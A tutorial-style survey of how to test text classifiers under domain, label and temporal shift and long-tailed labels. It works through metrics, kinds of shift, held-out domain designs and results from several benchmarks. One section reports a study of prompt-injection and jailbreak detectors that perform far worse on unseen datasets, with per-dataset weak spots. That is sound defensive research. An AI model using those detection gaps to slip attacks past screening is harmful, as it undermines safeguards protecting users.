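# Testing text classifiers under domain shift and long-tailed labels

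## What a robustness benchmark for text classifiers measures

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels from a fixed list to pieces of text. Examples include spam filters and systems that predict a star rating from the wording of a product review, propose diagnosis codes for a hospital's discharge summaries, or suggest subject headings for a library's new books. Developers train the program on texts that people have already labelled. They then run it on other labelled texts that were kept out of training and count how often its labels agree with the human ones.

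Most tests of a text classifier use texts from the same source and years as the training texts. A good score then shows that the classifier can handle more texts of the same kind, which is sometimes all its users need. A robustness benchmark uses test texts chosen to differ from the training texts in a particular way, and compares several classifiers under fixed scoring rules. The texts may differ in period or in domain, meaning a source or kind of text with its own regularities, such as a product category, a hospital or a genre. Researchers call test texts from the training domains and period in-distribution and all others out-of-distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data at test or in use, and domain shift is a distribution shift in which the domain changes.

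### One label or several

Some classification tasks allow exactly one label per text, and others allow several. *Exploring Selective Retrieval-Augmentation for Long-Tail Legal Text Classification* (Mao, 2025) uses one legal dataset of each kind. Each text in LEDGAR has a single label, while a text in UNFAIR-ToS can have several. A single-label classifier outputs the label with the highest score, while a multi-label classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, and the number of labels can be very large. *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?* (Kähler, Konermann and colleagues, 2026) studies subject headings at the German National Library, where the list has 204,056 terms and a book in the test set has about four of them. The classifiers in the study give each suggested term a confidence score, so the library can set a minimum score and a maximum number of terms per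 book.

Developers divide their labelled texts into three sets. They fit the classifier to the training set, then use the validation set (many papers call it the "development set") to make choices that fitting leaves open, such as the cut-off on confidence scores or the length of training. They compute the published score on the test set, which they must not use in either earlier step, because someone who tries fifty cut-offs on it and keeps the best one will report a score that is partly luck. *Extreme Multi-Label Legal Text Classification* (2019) introduces EURLEX57K, a collection of European Union laws with 45,000 documents for training and 6,000 each for validation and testing. If the validation set resembles the training set, developers will tune the cut-off for that kind of text, and it may work poorly under distribution shift.

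### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose that 100 texts out of 10,000 concern fires. A classifier puts the label "fire" on 80 texts and is right about 60 of them. Its precision, the share of its "fire" labels that are correct, is 60/80, or 75 percent. Its recall, the share of the real fire texts that it finds, is 60/100, or 60 percent. F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

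The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with perfect precision and 10 percent recall gets an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55. Accuracy is much less useful here. The fire classifier makes 60 mistakes in 10,000 texts (20 false alarms and 40 misses), so its accuracy is 99.4 percent, but a program that never outputs "fire" would reach 99.0 percent.

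F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, a convention that may well be wrong for a given user. Kähler and colleagues point out that a library which catalogues books without human review needs high precision, whereas recall matters more when a librarian checks the suggestions. A librarian can quickly strike out a bad heading but may never think of a missing one. When there are many labels, someone must also choose between micro-F1, which pools all the decisions into one score, and macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each label with equal weight.

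### Three kinds of shift

Write X for a text and Y for its label. P(X) describes which texts turn up and how often, and P(Y) gives the frequency of each label. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given a particular text, and P(X|Y) describes what the texts with a particular label look like. The probability of a text and a label together factorises in two equivalent ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y)

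Different kinds of shift correspond to different factors that move while others stay put.

In covariate shift, the distribution of texts, P(X), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given text, P(Y|X), stays the same. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, give the example of Twitter, which raised the maximum tweet length from 140 to 280 characters in 2017. Tweets about a politician became longer, but the extra length did not in itself make them more or less favourable.

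In label shift, the label frequencies P(Y) change while the distribution of texts within each label, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, if a firm starts diverting most of its fan mail to another office, complaints might rise from 10 to 50 percent of the mail left in the inbox, but both the complaints and the remaining fan letters would read as they did before.

P(Y|X) can change here even though the definition of a complaint has not. Suppose the word "refund" occurs in 60 percent of complaints and 10 percent of fan letters, and is the only clue. Before the change, 1,000 letters contain 100 complaints, 60 of them with the word, and 900 fan letters, 90 of them with the word, so a letter that mentions a refund is a complaint with probability 60/150, or 40 percent. After the change, there are 500 of each, and the word occurs in 300 complaints and 50 fan letters, so the probability is 300/350,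 or 86 percent. The best guess for the same letter therefore changes from fan letter to complaint. González and colleagues conclude that one has to recalibrate a classifier's probabilities after a label shift.

Concept shift is a change in the right label for a given text. González and colleagues turn star ratings into positive and negative labels by choosing a cutoff. If the cutoff moves from just below three stars to just above, every three-star review changes from positive to negative, even though its text is the same.

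The table sets out how González and colleagues fill in all four quantities.

| Shift | Mix of texts, P(X) | Label frequencies, P(Y) | Texts within each label | Label for a given text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | changes | may change | changes | stays |
| Label | changes | changes | stays | changes where the text leaves doubt |
| Concept | stays | changes | changes | changes |

The names and definitions of these shifts vary between papers. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, use "label shift" for any change in P(Y), even if the texts within each label also change, and "concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X). *Shift Happens* (2021) repeats an older scheme with a residual category for cases where both conditional probabilities change, and warns that such cases are hard to adapt to.

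### Why real shifts mix them

Pure cases of one kind of shift are rare outside experiments. For example, P(X), P(Y) and P(X|Y) all change when a classifier trained on book reviews is used on electronics reviews. The vocabulary is different, and so is the distribution of ratings. In the Amazon reviews that González and colleagues analysed, one-star ratings rise from 9.3 percent of the total for books to 19.3 percent for electronics, while five-star ratings fall from 58.2 to 45.7 percent.

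Coarse labels cause a related confusion, because how one classifies a shift depends partly on how finely the labels are divided. If a phone maker ships a faulty battery, complaints become more frequent and a larger share of them are about batteries, so the mix of texts under the label "complaint" changes too. If the firm had used a separate label for battery complaints, the same events could have counted as a pure label shift. González and colleagues discuss cases of this form and call them local covariate shift.

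Some shifts satisfy two definitions at once. When each text fully determines its label, a change in label frequencies leaves both P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) unchanged, so it is both a label shift and a covariate shift. The table avoids this overlap only because González and colleagues stipulate that P(X|Y) changes in covariate shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) holds that, under its assumptions, the two cannot be told apart from data alone. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) treats a combined case, in which the new probability of each text-label pair equals the old one times a factor for the text and a factor for the label. Any such shift can be described as a label shift and a covariate shift applied in either order.

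A method that copes with one kind of shift may fail under another. González and colleagues tested methods for estimating what share of a batch of reviews is positive. Counting a classifier's outputs missed the true share by 3.5 percentage points on average when training and test shares matched, and by almost 17 points when they differed by 50 points. A method known as SLD, which alternately re-estimates the label shares and the classifier's probabilities until they stop changing, kept the error below 3 points in both situations. Yet no method in the study, including SLD, performed well under every kind of shift they simulated. The exact figures may not generalize, because the experiments used two labels and a simple word-based classifier, but the results are a good reason to distrust claims of robustness that don't specify the kind of shift.

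### The long tail

In most large collections, a few labels appear very often and most hardly ever appear. When the label counts are plotted from highest to lowest, the curve drops steeply and then flattens into a long tail. The frequent labels form the head of the distribution, and the rare ones form the tail.

EURLEX57K has 4,271 labels: 746 occur in more than 50 training documents, 3,362 occur in between 1 and 50, and 163 are zero-shot labels, which appear in the validation or test documents but never in training. Medical coding, where the labels are codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), has a similar distribution. *Probability-Biased Attention over Directed Bipartite Graphs for Long-Tail ICD Coding* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a count for MIMIC-IV, a large set of hospital records, in which over 70 percent of 26,096 codes occur fewer than 10 times, while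 chronic conditions such as diabetes dominate. *An Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC) Library Dataset* (D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues, 2026) presents a library catalogue of 136,569 records. The catalogue uses 41,218 subjects, but only 6,164, about 15 percent, occur in all three of the training, validation and test sets.

Labels in law, medicine and librarianship are probably long-tailed for the same reason. Their vocabularies are designed to make fine distinctions, so they have an entry for nearly every disease or topic anyone might need, while most documents fall under the few that come up every day. The vocabularies also grow. Experts revise the thesaurus in *Reading the Neighborhood* (2026) every year, partly from keywords that librarians have added by hand, and a new term will usually start with few indexed documents or none. These rare labels matter to users. Kähler and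 colleagues note that people searching for specific literature are most interested in the most specialised subjects.

Researchers don't agree on how few training documents make a label rare. *An Empirical Study on Large-Scale Multi-Label Text Classification* (2020) counts a label as frequent if it has more than 50 training documents for EU law, more than 5 for hospital records, and more than 100 for product descriptions. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) counts a hospital code as rare if it has 100 or fewer. A hospital code with 30 training documents is therefore frequent in the first study and rare in the second, so a claim of good performance on rare labels means little without the cutoff.

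The long tail also affects the choice of test texts. A random sample of hospital notes contains mostly common codes, so a classifier can score well on it while failing on rarer ones. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* therefore draws 50 notes from each of three frequency bands. As a result, an average over those 150 notes does not reflect the mix of cases on a ward.

### The question behind a benchmark

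Which classifier scores higher can depend on which errors the benchmark counts. Kähler and colleagues compared XR-Transformer, which they trained on books with existing subject headings, with LLM-Ensemble, which combines suggestions from several large language models. Given the opening 30,000 characters of each book, XR-Transformer led on F1, by 0.398 to 0.364. With extra weight on rare subjects, LLM-Ensemble led by 0.362 to 0.339. Librarians then rated how useful the suggestions would be as search terms, whether or not the formal cataloguing rules allowed them. On a version of F1 based on those ratings, LLM-Ensemble led by 0.601 to 0.512.

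Model rankings can also depend on when the test data was written. Holzinger and Colletti trained models to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews and tested them on reviews from the training period and from later. Recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in order, had the lowest error on reviews from the training period, but their error increased the most on later reviews.

A benchmark needs to specify which classifier it tests, which texts the classifier will be used on and when, and which errors matter most. A firm that wants to sort next year's email and a clinic that wants help coding rare diseases would need different test sets, and probably different metrics.

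### A running example

Suppose a company trains a classifier on 10,000 incident reports, each with exactly one of five labels, A to E. A year later, it receives the same five kinds of report in different proportions.

| Label | Reports in training | Share of reports a year later | Classifier's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 45% | 95% |
| B | 2,500 | 25% | 85% |
| C | 1,000 | 15% | 70% |
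| D | 400 | 10% | 50% |
| E | 100 | 5% | 20% |

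## Choosing which domains to hold out

Suppose the company with the incident reports collects them at eight sites and plans to open a ninth. A random split puts reports from all eight sites into both the training set and the test set, so the score measures how well the classifier handles more reports from those same sites. To get some idea of how it will perform at the ninth, the company can train on seven sites and test on the eighth. The test set then contains forms, abbreviations and phrasing that were not in the training data, as the new site's reports will.

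### From an expected change to a split

A designer should first write down what will be different when the classifier is in use. If it will run at sites that supplied no training data, the design should split the data by site. If new staff will write the reports, it should split by author, and if the classifier will read next year's reports, by date. People who skip this step tend to split by whichever column the data has, and may measure a change that nobody expects.

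The data must then contain a field that marks the change, such as a site code, an author number or the name of the dataset from which a text came. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which every example carries a domain label of this kind. They treat the data as a mixture. Each domain d has its own distribution of texts and labels, P_d, and the training and test sets draw on the domains in proportions q_d:

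P_train = Σ q_d(train) × P_d

P_test = Σ q_d(test) × P_d

Koh and colleagues call a shift domain generalization if the training and test data have no domains in common, and subpopulation shift if every test domain also occurs in training but the shares differ. Opening a ninth site is a case of domain generalization, while a site that grows from 2 to 20 percent of all reports produces a subpopulation shift. They typically score domain generalization by the average error on the new domains, and subpopulation shift by the error on the worst domain, because an average can hide a small group on which the classifier does badly.

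Every text from a held-out domain has to be kept out of training. If 50 reports from the eighth site stay in training, the classifier can learn that site's template from them. Smaller clusters of related texts also have to be kept together. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided peer reviews between training and validation by paper, so that all reviews of the same paper were in the same set.

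Counting the labels in each domain before fixing the split shows whether holding out a domain would remove much of a rare label's training data. In the running example, label E has only 100 training reports. If 70 of them come from the eighth site, holding out that site leaves 30, and recall on E will probably fall even if the eighth site's reports are written exactly like the others. A second classifier, trained on the same number of reports per label but drawn from all eight sites, can serve as a control. Both classifiers are then tested on the same eighth-site reports, which neither has seen. Since the amount of training data is equal, any difference between their scores comes from the missing site.

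The validation set needs a domain of its own too. With eight sites, the company could train on six, use the seventh to choose cut-offs and settings, and keep the eighth for the test.

### Matching labels and removing copies

A held-out domain is a fair test only if its labels follow the same rules as the training labels. If one site files near misses under C and another files them under D, a classifier that sees only the text cannot match both, and some of its apparent errors will be disagreements between the sites. The company can check this by having the same two people relabel a couple of hundred reports from each site without knowing which site each report came from. If they agree with the original labels 92 percent of the time at seven sites and 75 percent at the eighth, the eighth site's labels need correcting before anyone uses them for testing.

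Such repair is not always possible. One WILDS task is to predict the star rating of an Amazon review, with each reviewer as a domain. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) points out that reviewers differ in their rating habits, so the same wording can go with different ratings. This is concept shift between domains, and there is no correct rating to restore. In the paper's experiment, the classifier also received 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Accuracy rose both on average and for the reviewers on whom the classifier did worst. Some of the errors on unseen reviewers therefore probably came from personal rating habits that a single review does not reveal.

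Copies cause the opposite error by making the held-out score too high. If the same text occurs in two domains and the designer holds out only one, the classifier has already been trained on the test text. Exact matching catches the simplest cases. When Shen and colleagues trained on several benchmarks at once, they also removed every training example that shared a run of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a test example. Applying this rule to standard forms takes some judgement, because two incident reports can share 30 words of boilerplate and still describe different incidents.

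### One domain, each in turn, or a separate dataset

There are three common ways of turning these rules into a test.

| Design | What it measures | Training runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed held-out domain | Transfer to that domain | One | The domain may be unusual |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Transfer to each domain from all the others | One per domain | All domains may share the habits of one collection |
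| Separately built dataset | Transfer to texts that other people collected and labelled | One | Text, collection method and labelling rules change together |

A fixed held-out domain suits a public benchmark, since everyone can compare results on the same texts, and it suits a company that knows which domain it will enter next. But it gives only one observation of how the classifier performs on a new domain. If reports from the eighth site happen to be unusually clear, the test will overestimate performance on other new sites, and collecting another thousand reports from the eighth site won't correct that.

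Leave-one-domain-out testing shows how much the result varies between domains. The company would get eight scores, and their spread is often more informative than their average. The number of domains matters more here than the number of texts, because eight sites give only eight observations of how a classifier performs at an unfamiliar site. Even these observations are not independent, since any two of the eight classifiers share most of their training data.

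A separately built dataset differs most from the training data, and it can reveal quirks common to a whole collection. Its results are also the hardest to interpret, because a low score may come from new vocabulary, different labelling rules, or texts that are hard for anyone to classify.

### The text tasks in WILDS

Koh and colleagues wanted realistic shifts that made performance drop substantially. They also required training data from several domains, so that a training method might learn what the domains have in common. Two of their ten tasks involve classifying ordinary text, and these two have different designs.

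The Amazon task holds out reviewers. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* reports 245,502 training reviews by 1,252 reviewers and 100,050 test reviews by 1,334 others. The main score is 10th-percentile accuracy, which is found by computing the classifier's accuracy for each reviewer and taking the value below which a tenth of the reviewers fall.

Chance lowers this score because each reviewer has only 75 test reviews on average. If the classifier had a 70 percent chance of being right on every review, regardless of reviewer, the accuracies measured on 75 reviews each would still have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the 10th percentile would be near 63 percent. A gap of 7 points between the average and the 10th percentile could therefore arise without any real difference between reviewers.

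Anyone comparing published scores should also check which version of the data each paper used. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports 1,000,124 training reviews for the same task, about four times as many.

Product category and time are more obvious ways to split Amazon reviews, but Koh and colleagues list both among the shifts that caused no drop in performance. That was a sensible reason to leave those splits out of a benchmark meant for developing better training methods. However, because they selected shifts that lower performance, WILDS can't be used to estimate how often a change of domain lowers it. A shop about to sell a new kind of product should still hold out a category, and would learn something useful if the score stayed level.

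CivilComments, the other text task, holds out no domain. It contains 448,000 online comments, and the classifier has to decide whether each is toxic. The domains are comments that mention particular demographic groups, such as Christians or Black people, and all of them occur in the training data. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A classifier that has learned to associate the name of a minority with abuse will label many harmless comments about that minority as toxic, but this hardly affects its overall accuracy.

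Later results on CivilComments show that the choice of score can change which method ranks higher. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared a generative classifier with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method of training a classifier to minimise average loss over examples. The generative classifier estimates how probable the whole comment would be if it were toxic and if it were harmless, and picks the label that makes it more probable. ERM reached 90.6 percent accuracy on in-distribution data and 53.3 percent on the worst group, while the generative classifier reached 79.8 and 61.4 percent. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch to make the comparison fair, so these figures do not show the best accuracy achievable on the task.

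### Testing on other people's datasets

GLUE is a set of English language-understanding tasks that researchers used for years to compare models. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps GLUE's training sets for eight of the tasks and tests models on 15 datasets from outside GLUE. For example, a model trained to classify sentiment in GLUE's film reviews is tested on reviews from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian shop Flipkart.

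The labels in the outside datasets had to match the training labels, so some had to be converted. One dataset scored the similarity of two sentences as a decimal number, which Yang and colleagues rounded to a whole number from 0 to 4. Rounding makes the comparison possible, but it also means that a small disagreement between annotators near a rounding boundary can change the label.

The best model in the main comparison, ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.2 on GLUE and 74.6 on the outside tests, a drop of 14.6 points. Yang and colleagues also gave human annotators instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then had them label 1,000 texts from each outside dataset. Human scores fell about half as much, from 87.1 to 80.1, so roughly half of the model's drop may reflect harder texts or different labelling conventions. This estimate is rough because Yang and colleagues described the human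 scores on three of the eight tasks as still provisional.

The main comparison is now dated, since its models are from 2018 to 2020 and the largest had 774 million parameters. The human baseline is still worth copying, because without one it is hard to tell how much of a drop in performance is due to the classifier.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On sentiment, ELECTRA-large scored 94.7 on the outside datasets, above the annotators' 92.4, so the change from film reviews to shop reviews was apparently not a hard test. On judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the model scored 37.9, well below the annotators' 59.0.

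*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023) makes this complaint about earlier work in general and introduces BOSS, a suite of 20 datasets for five tasks, whose test datasets must be clearly distinct from the training data and challenging for models. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), each task has one large, varied dataset for training and in-distribution testing, and three others for out-of-distribution testing. In the 2023 paper's experiments, which used the models of that time, five established methods for improving robustness brought no significant gain over ordinary fine-tuning. With plenty of training data, small fine-tuned models did better than large language models in-distribution, while large models with a few examples in the prompt did better out-of-distribution.

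Choosing hard datasets keeps a benchmark from being solved immediately, but a dataset can be hard for reasons unrelated to a change of domain. One example from the survey is Dynasent, a sentiment dataset whose creators used an adversarial procedure to find sentences that existing models might get wrong. If a classifier trained on product reviews scores poorly on Dynasent, the low score reflects both the new source and the deliberately tricky sentences. A company that expects ordinary customers at a new site only needs to know the effect of the new source.

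### Eighteen datasets of malicious prompts

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied leave-one-domain-out to classifiers that screen prompts sent to large language models. Malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (wording meant to bypass a model's safety training), attempts to extract hidden information, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or other document the model processes). Researchers usually pool several public collections of such prompts, add harmless text, and split the pool at random.

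Fomin pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. For the main classifier, Fomin fed each prompt to the language model Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the activations, the internal numbers that the model computes, at the last token of the user's message. Fomin then trained a logistic regression on these 4,096 numbers to separate malicious from benign prompts.

Ordinary five-fold cross-validation divides the pool at random into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test set. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains on all the datasets except one and tests on the one left out. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a task, which left 17 rounds.

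The main score was AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Cross-validation produced an AUC of 0.996, and leave-one-dataset-out produced 0.912. The classifier therefore ranked 4 in 1,000 pairs wrongly when its training data included other prompts from the test prompts' datasets, and 88 in 1,000 when it did not. Three other language models gave similar results, and the reported gaps across all four ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

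Fomin computed the 0.912 AUC by pooling the scores of 17 classifiers into one ranking. If the classifier that never saw Enron emails generally gives higher scores than the one that never saw HarmBench, the pooled AUC falls, even if each would work well with its own cut-off. The best cut-offs varied widely between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73. But a company that deploys a detector has to fix a cut-off before it sees the new prompts, so its users would experience much of this loss. The results for the three other language models are biased slightly upward, because Fomin chose which layer's activations to read by leave-one-dataset-out accuracy.

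The average of about 80 percent is a poor guide to accuracy on a new dataset, because results varied widely between datasets. With a cut-off of 0.5, accuracy on a held-out dataset ranged from 42.8 percent for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 99.6 percent for Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. The results also depended on the language model. The Llama-based classifier caught 98.9 percent of the hidden instructions in InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks through software tools, while a classifier based on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

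For six datasets with official test sets, Fomin compared test-set accuracy after training on the same source to accuracy after leaving the whole dataset out of training.

| Dataset | Official test prompts | Accuracy, source seen | Prompts in leave-one-out test | Accuracy, source unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 27,728 | 99.5% | 10,114 | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 10,000 | 94.5% | 10,000 | 69.1% |
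| Qualifire | 5,000 | 95.8% | 5,000 | 77.8% |
| Enron | 4,000 | 99.2% | 10,000 | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 2,060 | 97.9% | 8,236 | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 116 | 80.2% | 546 | 77.7% |

As Fomin acknowledges, the two accuracies in each row come from different pools of prompts, so the gaps only approximate how much accuracy drops on an unseen source. Deepset's 2.5-point gap corresponds to three prompts in the official test set. The gaps of 17 to 25 points on the first four datasets are harder to explain by sampling alone.

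Accuracy also depended on what counted as one domain. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, so holding out one leaves similar material in the training data. When Fomin held out the whole category, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1 to 44.6 percent. Designers should hold out datasets if they expect new collections of familiar attacks, and categories if they expect new kinds of attack.

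### Recognising the dataset

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A classifier trained on them can learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. If every Enron email is benign, anything typical of Enron emails predicts "benign", including the header layout. The shortcut is even more obvious in Mosscap, where every prompt is an attempt to extract a password and Fomin placed the same instruction about a secret password before each one. A classifier could label all of Mosscap correctly by detecting that instruction, without using the text of the attack.

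Mixed datasets only reduce the problem. On the five datasets with a fair mixture of both classes, the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out scores still averaged 12.5 points.

Fomin tested how recognisable the datasets were by training a classifier on the same activations to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing among the 18 datasets. Accuracy rose to 96.6 percent on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The test takes little compute, and anyone who pools datasets can run it first. A high score shows that dataset identity is available as a shortcut, but not whether the classifier of interest uses it.

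Fomin therefore also looked at the weight the malicious-prompt classifier gives each feature. If w is a feature's weight after training on all the datasets, and w(−i) is its weight after training without dataset i, then the feature's retention is the smallest value of w(−i)/w over all datasets. One feature that seemed to separate malicious from benign prompts well kept only 3 percent of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out, so most of its apparent value came from that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28 percent) had a retention below 0.5. That cutoff is a convention. Moving it to 0.3 lowers the share of suspect features to 14 percent, and moving it to 0.7 raises the share to 56 percent.

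Deleting these 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts explain the gap.

Seven remedies also failed to close the gap. Fomin tried adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for retaining information about the dataset, but the gain of 0.4 points was unstable between runs. Two schemes that gave small datasets more weight lowered the aggregate result by 1.0 and 0.5 points, and giving attack categories equal weight lowered it by 0.8. Balancing the classes made practically no difference. Setting suspect features to zero gained 0.7 points, but Fomin tried this on another language model, Gemma-3-27B.

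In the seventh and most informative remedy, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, and the result got worse by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Information about the source and about malice seem to overlap, so deleting one damages the other. The effects on individual datasets were large, with a gain of 21 points on one and a loss of 34 on another. Fomin did not search the settings of these methods exhaustively, and better-tuned versions might work better.

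Fomin found that 10.5 percent of the prompts, all of them benign, had exact copies in another dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out prevents leakage from copies within a dataset but, contrary to the paper's claim, not from copies across datasets, because a prompt that occurs in two benign datasets stays in training when only one of them is held out. For this reason, Fomin seems right that removing the copies would, if anything, widen the gap.

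Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and such firms have an interest in how buyers judge detectors. The evaluation code is public, so others can check the result. Fomin notes that the method needs access to a model's activations, which providers of closed models do not give, and that the tests use fixed collections of prompts, so they do not cover attackers who adapt to the detector. If the pooled datasets were constructed in the same way, leave-one-dataset-out will understate how much performance drops in real use. If they differ from real traffic, it may understate or overstate the drop.

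### New topics and new benchmarks

Switching to a different dataset changes many things at once. Shen and colleagues tried to separate some of these changes in a study of classifiers that distinguish machine-written from human-written text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on one benchmark at a time. For most comparisons they used the true-positive rate at a 1 percent false-positive rate, which is the share of machine-written texts the detector catches when its cut-off is set to wrongly flag only 1 percent of human-written texts.

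The MAGE benchmark covers ten domains and 27 text generators. Shen and colleagues trained a detector on nine domains and tested it on the tenth, with the same generators throughout. The detector caught 80.1 percent of machine-written texts on MAGE's ordinary test set, but an average of 58.8 percent on held-out domains. The worst result was 27.4 percent on XSum, a collection of news summaries. The best was 86.6 percent, which is higher than the ordinary score, so some held-out domains must be easier than the MAGE average. Genre and format may change along with topic, since MAGE's domains come from different sources.

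They then trained on one benchmark and tested on another, so the text generators could also differ between training and testing. The table gives the share of machine-written texts detected at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
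| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

The score of the detector trained on MAGE fell by 27 to 76 points when the benchmark changed, compared with an average of 21 points when the domain changed within MAGE. The exception was HC3, an early collection of answers by people and ChatGPT, on which the detector caught 89.6 percent, more than on MAGE itself. HC3 has only one generator and is probably easy.

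Such a table is best read by column, because each column keeps the test set fixed. The detector trained on MIRAGE did better on IntelLabs than on MIRAGE, but a detector trained on IntelLabs did better still, catching 99.9 percent there, so the change of benchmark reduced performance. Small differences deserve little weight, since Shen and colleagues ran each experiment once and used a larger version of RoBERTa for MAGE and MIRAGE than for the others.

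To hold the false-positive rate in the table at 1 percent on a new benchmark, one has to set the cut-off with human-written texts from that benchmark. In the experiments with held-out MAGE domains, the detector gave 60.4 percent of human-written texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written, so a teacher who relied on a fixed cut-off of 0.95 would have accused most of the human authors.

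### When a known source changes

Holding out a domain tests the classifier on an unfamiliar source. A classifier can also do poorly on a familiar source if the frequency of each label within that source changes. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) call this provenance shift in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* and define it as a change in P(Y|Z), where Y is the label and Z is the source of the text.

One of their examples is a classifier that looks for mentions of substance abuse in notes from two clinics. For the training set, the first clinic deliberately picked notes likely to contain such mentions. Once the classifier is in use, that clinic sends all its notes. The classifier may have learned to associate the clinic's abbreviations with substance abuse, and so overpredict it in that clinic's notes. Holding out a clinic would not reveal this problem, because both clinics are in the training data and remain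 in use.

Tan and colleagues test for the problem by resampling. With two sources and two labels, they measure the link between them as

log α = log [P(Y=1 | Z=1) / P(Y=1 | Z=0)]

In their experiments, the two labels are equally common, and so are the two sources. They set log α (in base 10) to −0.6 for training, so about 20 percent of texts from source 1 and 80 percent from source 0 are positive. They then build test sets with values of log α from −1 to 1. At 0.6, the proportions are reversed. A classifier that ignored the text and guessed the label from the source would be right 80 percent of the time on data like the training set, but only 20 percent on the reversed set. The overall frequency of each label and each source is the same in both, so an ordinary check for label shift would not detect the change.

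On three collections of clinical notes and online posts, ordinary training averaged 0.57 accuracy on the worst group in the reversed test sets. Discarding training examples until the source no longer predicted the label raised this to 0.65, and duplicating examples for the same purpose raised it to 0.64. Fifteen more elaborate methods averaged between 0.56 and 0.62.

This success is consistent with Fomin's experiments, in which balancing the classes did not help, because most of Fomin's datasets contain only one class. Reweighting cannot balance the labels within a dataset that has no benign prompts. Anyone building a collection of this kind should therefore try to get examples of every label from every source, which is much easier to arrange before collecting the data than afterward.

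With rare labels, even that may not be enough. Tan and colleagues studied only two sources and two labels, and warn that the method needs very large samples when there are many categories. For example, suppose each of the eight sites supplied 1,250 incident reports, and one site has only 2 of the 100 reports with label E. To make E equally frequent everywhere by discarding E reports, the company would have to cut every site to 2 E reports, leaving 16 in total. To keep the other 98, it would instead have to discard about 1,070 of that site's 1,250 reports.

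## Splitting the data by time

The company with the incident reports will use its classifier on future reports. Even if it never opens another site, staff will switch to new forms, new machines will fail in new ways, and some kinds of incident will become more common. A random split hides these changes because it puts reports from the same week in both the training and test sets. A chronological split puts earlier texts in the training set and later ones in the test set, which is closer to how people use most classifiers.

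### Building the split

A text usually has more than one date. Suppose an employee writes a report on 3 March, the safety office receives it on 10 March, and a reviewer labels it on 20 April. The date of receipt should decide whether the report goes into the test set, because the classifier would have to label it then. For training, the date of labelling matters too, since no developer could have used the label before 20 April.

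Many databases also store the date of the last edit, and a designer who sorts by it will put old texts in the test set. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi et al., 2022) sorts arXiv preprints by update date, so a paper submitted in 2008 and revised in 2018 can count as a text from 2018. Its yearly totals fall from 229,161 papers in 2009 to 56,295 in 2010, a drop that changes in new submissions cannot plausibly explain. Edits can also change the text. If reviewers add the cause of an incident to the report while labelling it, the company needs the report as it first arrived.

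The planned use of the classifier should determine where to cut the data. If the company will retrain the classifier every January and leave it unchanged for the rest of the year, it should train on data up to the end of one year and test on the following twelve months. Testing on a full year also averages out seasonal variation. The cut determines how many examples of a rare label remain on each side, which matters for label E, with its 100 reports, and even more in legal and medical collections.

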